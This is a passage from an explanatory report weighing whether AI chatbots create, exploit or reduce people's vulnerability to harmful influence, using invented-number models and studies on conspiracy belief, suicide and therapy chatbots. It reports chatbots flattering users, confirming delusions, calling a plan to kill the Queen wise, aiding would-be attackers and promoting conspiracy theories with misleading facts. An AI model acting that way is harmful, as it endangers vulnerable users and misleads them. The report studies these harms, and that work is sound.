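Human advisers flatter people too. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people often fit their advice to what the other person already thinks, and nearly half of their own human advisers affirmed the plan they heard. Flattery seems to be about equally effective from a person or a chatbot. In one of Cheng's experiments, people read identical replies labelled as coming from an AI or a person. They trusted the person more, but the label did not change how much the reply affected their judgement. Chatbots differ mainly in how often they flatter and how easy they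 are to reach, while a friend who hears the same grievance every night may eventually lose patience or suggest seeing a doctor.

Shared delusional disorder is a closer parallel to the delusion cases. Traditionally, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them who has no such illness. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison may be more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on and the user is not simply adopting someone else's delusion. The latest diagnostic manuals no longer list shared delusion as a separate disorder.

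When the user brings the idea, the user is more like the ill partner, and the chatbot is like the suggestible one who accepts the delusion and repeats it back. In both parallels, someone has lost an independent check on what they believe. But a human partner may come to doubt the delusion through people outside the relationship, while the chatbot has mostly what the user has told it.

Some online groups also encourage self-harm. A person who joins one may meet many people who treat it as reasonable, which creates a pressure to conform that is largely absent with a single chatbot. Individuals have also encouraged strangers to end their lives. William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse in Minnesota, did so in online chat rooms while posing as a suicidal young woman. A court convicted him in 2011, but in 2014 the state's supreme court ruled that encouraging or advising suicide was protected speech,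 although assisting it could still be a crime.

Melchert-Dinkel wanted people to die, but there is no sign that any chatbot company did. Many people who join groups that encourage self-harm, such as the Blue Whale groups, are already in distress, so it is hard to tell how much harm the groups add. A chatbot can reach people who would never look for such a group. Adam Raine first used ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and turned to it again when he began to think about suicide.

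## Whether chatbots create a new vulnerability, exploit an old one or reduce it

There are three main views of how chatbots affect people's vulnerability to harmful influence. The first is that chatbots exploit a weakness that no earlier source of influence could reach. The second is that they exploit the same weakness that leads people to obey orders, accept dares and follow bad advice, but make it cheaper and easier to exploit. The third is that they make people less vulnerable by replacing worse advice and worse pressure.

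If chatbots create a new vulnerability, some people will do things at a chatbot's urging that they would not have done at any human's. If chatbots exploit an old vulnerability, the effect on each person could be ordinary or even small, and the extra harm would come from the number of encounters. If chatbots reduce vulnerability, they will prevent more dangerous acts than they cause. Different answers could be true of different people.

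### Whether chatbots can do anything earlier persuaders could not

The best argument that chatbots create a new vulnerability is that they remove interruptions people may have depended on without noticing. Someone with a dangerous idea eventually had no one left to listen, because friends went to bed, lost patience or told somebody else. The argument fails if letters, cults, confidence tricksters or online forums had already removed these interruptions.

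Constant availability partly predates chatbots. A cult that houses its members can influence them day and night. Letters took days to arrive, and online forums are open at all hours but often slow to reply, a delay that Kumar and colleagues list among the known limits of online peer support. A chatbot answers in seconds, which could matter in a suicidal crisis that would have passed before anyone on a forum replied.

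Privacy from onlookers is older still. Letters offered it, and confidence tricksters often ask their victims to keep the relationship secret. A chatbot offers more privacy, since the user doesn't have to confide in a human at all. But most young people don't seem to find this easier than talking to a friend. In a survey of 3,800 Europeans aged 11 to 25, described in Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows*, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 68% with friends and 37% with a psychologist. There may still be a small group who would confide only in a chatbot, which these overall figures would not show.

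Con artists and cults have long given people patient attention, but it was expensive to provide. A con artist will court a victim for months if there is money in it, but he can work on only a few people at once and drops those who don't pay. Cults divide the work among their members. A chatbot can respond to the same grievance every night at very little cost, so tireless attention is now available to people whom no con artist would have thought worth the effort.

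Flatterers have always fitted their agreement to the person they are flattering. Online forums can easily confirm a conspiracy theory that many people share, but they are less able to confirm a belief peculiar to one person, such as Stein-Erik Soelberg's, which he shared with ChatGPT, that his mother had put drugs into his car's air vents. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University in North Carolina surveyed 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, and more than a third said their chatbot agreed with them too much. Noticing flattery may offer some protection, but people can still enjoy flattery they recognise.

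Output at superhuman speed has no real precedent. A library contains more claims than anyone could check, but it doesn't answer objections. Speed also has a measurable effect, since the AI's lead over elite debaters disappeared when researchers limited the length and pace of its replies. Even so, speed seems to work through people's old tendency to give way when presented with many apparent facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI's arguments also persuaded people who believed they were talking to a human expert, so those people were responding to the arguments themselves rather than to the fact that a machine had made them.

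No earlier source of influence seems to have combined all five features. A cult is patient and always present but not private, and a letter is private but slow. The strongest remaining argument for a new vulnerability is therefore that the features together can have effects that they can't have separately, such as sustaining the feedback loop in which a user and a chatbot build up a delusion. Nobody has tested this by removing one feature at a time. In the Vanderbilt records, chatbots worsened existing symptoms much more often than they triggered new ones, which fits an old vulnerability better.

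Evidence about who is most easily persuaded also suggests that the vulnerability is an old one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whichever side it argued, much as patients who trust their doctor are more likely to take the doctor's advice. Frequent AI users changed their beliefs less. Experience may therefore reduce any weakness specific to AI, although frequent users in an experiment may differ from people who talk to a chatbot all night.

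Chatbots may therefore create a new vulnerability in a small group, particularly isolated people with a private delusion that nobody else would have encouraged. There is little sign that they create one in most people.

### An old weakness at a larger scale

The argument for an old weakness needs no new psychology. The formula for extra harmful acts shows how it works with some invented numbers.

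Suppose a chatbot holds 100 million conversations, urges something dangerous in 1 of every 100,000, and has an added effect of 1%. Its 1,000 harmful pushes lead to 10 extra acts. Now suppose an authority has 1,000 encounters, gives a harmful order in 1 of every 100, and has an added effect of 40%. Those 10 harmful orders lead to 4 extra acts. The table shows the results when one number changes at a time.

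| Change to the invented numbers | Extra acts from chatbot | Extra acts from authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Chatbot holds 40 million conversations | 4 | 4 |
| Chatbot urges harm in 1 of 10,000 conversations | 100 | 4 |
| Chatbot urges harm in 1 of 1 million conversations | 1 | 4 |
| Chatbot's added effect is 0.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Authority's added effect is 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Authority has 100 million encounters | 10 | 400,000 |

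A tenfold change in any term changes the result tenfold, so the comparison depends on how far each term can realistically vary. The authority's added effect has little room to grow. Even if everyone who would not otherwise have acted obeyed, the authority would only match the chatbot. Reach and the harmful-push rate can each differ between sources by a factor of many thousands. The chatbot's added effect is also uncertain enough to reverse the result, since nobody has measured it for a dangerous act.

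The last row shows that the answer also depends on what is being compared. One chatbot causes more harm than one authority in this example, but a country has many bosses, doctors and officers. A hundred thousand authorities like this one would have as many encounters as the chatbot and cause 40,000 times as many extra acts as it does. The example therefore shows that one company's product can cause more harm than one person in authority, even if hardly anyone does what it urges, but it doesn't show that chatbots cause more harm than human authority as a whole.

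#### Current reach and harmful-push rates

Reach is the best documented of the three terms. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI every day, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots.

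These surveys count people, but a company's exposure to rare failures depends on the number of conversations, and one person can have thousands. The surveys also include harmless advice about homework or clothes. Still, they suggest that chatbots have joined friends and family as a routine source of advice. In a Korean survey of 1,110 young jobseekers, 31% said they would take a worry first to a friend, 26% to AI, 18% to family and 4% to a professional counsellor, according to Kim Da-un (2026) of the news site iNews24.

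The harmful-push rate is much less certain, but it clearly depends on the model. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people interested in committing violence. Eight of 10 popular chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases. These figures are not harmful-push rates for ordinary use, because the testers were looking for failures and most of the failures were practical help rather than encouragement. But the differences between products show that companies have a good deal of control over how their chatbots respond.

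People can also deliberately use chatbots to manipulate others. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when told to argue for a theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when told to argue against. The standard version of GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the theories. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper about the companion app, describes such products as an attempt at "intimacy at scale". With a chatbot, a manipulator can try to win the trust of thousands of people mainly by writing a set of instructions, without spending hours talking to each person.

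### Relief from worse advice and pressure

The argument that chatbots reduce vulnerability depends on what people would do without them. Many have no wise friend or therapist to consult. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, cite an estimate that 58% of people with clinical-level mental health problems seek no professional help. Even a mediocre chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice could make people safer if they would otherwise talk to no one, be dared by peers or turn to a forum that encourages self-harm.

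#### Talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

The best experimental evidence that chatbots can reduce vulnerability comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then had them talk to GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes. The AI tried to refute that evidence or, in the control group, discussed an unrelated topic. The refutations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

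The study shows that a chatbot can weaken beliefs that many psychologists thought evidence could not change. However, most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and Costello told Axios, "It's not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024). In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

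Protecting people is harder when a belief is new and few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested conversations with an AI within days of two attacks, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. These conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and about 6 compared with reading a list of facts. Follow-ups after later attacks gave mixed results. The conversations about Kirk's death had no effect on support for political violence, but hardly anyone supported it to begin with.

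In all these experiments, researchers told the AI to argue against the conspiracy theory. An ordinary chatbot that tends to agree with its user may not do so, and the same technology can promote a conspiracy theory about as well as it can refute one. The results therefore show that chatbots could protect people, but not that they usually do.

#### People who say a chatbot saved them

Some users credit a chatbot with saving their life. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty of them (3%) wrote that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. They weren't asked about this, so they were less likely to be saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

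The figure is still weak evidence of how many lives Replika saved. The study had no comparison group, and all the students had used the app for more than a month, so people who had disliked it or been harmed by it were less likely to be included. Anyone who had died could not answer. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias. Most importantly, people can't know what they would have done without the app, just as a family that says a chatbot caused a death can't know whether the person would have died without it.

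The survey took place in late 2021, when Replika had scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. That December, a Replika companion told Jaswant Singh Chail that his plan to kill the Queen was wise. The same product may well have protected some users while encouraging Chail. Other chatbots may lack even the safeguards Replika had. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, discusses the survey alongside a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

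#### Trials of mental-health chatbots

Randomised trials avoid having to guess what would have happened without the chatbot. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Both chatbots reduced scores on one depression questionnaire, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations more than no treatment. Neither significantly changed anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, and the therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT.

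This evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants knew which group they were in and rated themselves, and only 39% of the therapy group completed all their sessions. The trial excluded people receiving psychiatric treatment, who may be among the most vulnerable. It also relied mainly on GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the San Francisco lawsuits. A chatbot could help users on average and still be disastrous in rare cases. The trial reported no safety incidents among its 104 chatbot users, but the true rate could still be nearly 3%.

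*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 trials with 1,301 participants. Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations on average, which would leave a typical chatbot user less depressed than about 66% of the comparison group. Anxiety did not improve. But eight of the 10 chatbots chose from prepared replies instead of writing their own. Those eight could hardly have improvised a dangerous drug schedule or joined in a delusion, so the trials are weak evidence about the safety of ChatGPT.

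#### What chatbots replace

Whether advice from AI reduces vulnerability depends on what advice the person would otherwise get. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, AI's lead over the most popular Reddit comments grew when raters considered long-term benefit. This was a demanding comparison, since people who post on a forum also receive worse comments than the most popular one. But the study excluded posts about self-harm and acute crises, covered only single replies, and did not assess safety. It is therefore better evidence for using AI for everyday advice than for relying on it in an emergency.

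If a chatbot replaces a friend who would have objected, the user loses a safeguard. There is some evidence that chatbots often add to human contact instead. In the Replika survey, 23% of the students who did not report a prevented suicide attempt said the app had stimulated their relationships with people, and 8% said it had displaced them. Most mentioned neither. According to *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 59% of the American companion users surveyed by Elon University would still rather talk to friends or family.

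The evidence on loneliness is less favourable. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. It found that talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Gallup found more loneliness among young people who used AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

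*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* suggests why the results are mixed. Students who felt supported by a chatbot tended to be less lonely later, but they also became more anxious about socialising, which predicted more loneliness. Support from people in their lives strengthened the benefit and weakened the risk. If this pattern reflects cause and effect, chatbots are least helpful to people who have nobody else to support them.

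Nobody has yet calculated the net effect of the harm and the protection. In the invented example, the chatbot caused 10 extra dangerous acts in 100 million conversations. Preventing one such act in every 10 million conversations would offset them. No existing study could detect a rate that low, so neither the lawsuits nor grateful users' accounts can show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

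### One fault and one correction for everyone

Everyone who uses the same model is exposed to the same mistakes, whereas human advisers make different ones. Suppose 10,000 human advisers each have a 1% chance of becoming dangerous. About 100 of them will, and the other 9,900 can contradict them. If a single chatbot with the same 1% chance advises all their clients instead, the average risk is the same, but there is a 1% chance that every client is in danger at once.

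The reply to this objection is that a company can also correct its model for everyone at once. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o after three days. Nobody can correct a human weakness in everyone at once. The man who posed as a policeman on the telephone used much the same trick for about a decade, because a manager who had learned to recognise it could not warn all the others.

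How much a correction helps depends on how quickly it comes. Suppose the invented chatbot holds its 100 million conversations every day, and a faulty update raises the rate at which it pushes users toward harm from 1 in 100,000 conversations to 1 in 10,000. The fault causes 90 additional harmful acts a day, for a total of 270 if the company fixes it after three days and 8,100 if the fix takes 90 days. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started flattering users, but a fault that appears only after weeks of conversation with a few psychotic users could last much longer before anyone recognised it.

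Technical corrections can work well. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, while its ability to refute them hardly changed. When promoting the theories, it still raised belief in them by 4.6 points, partly by selecting true facts that gave a false impression. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where researchers told it to, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

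But correcting one product doesn't change the others. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories in 88% to 97% of conversations. Users may also resist a correction, as many did when they publicly asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o after GPT-5 launched. Measures against individual users can fail too. Before Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI had banned her, but she opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT, according to Security Management.

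Correcting a model does not automatically correct what its users already believe. In the conspiracy experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the AI's false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Those participants received the correction immediately, from researchers who knew whom the AI had misled. A company that fixes a faulty model would have to find the affected users and persuade them to listen, and some might already have acted on the model's false claims.
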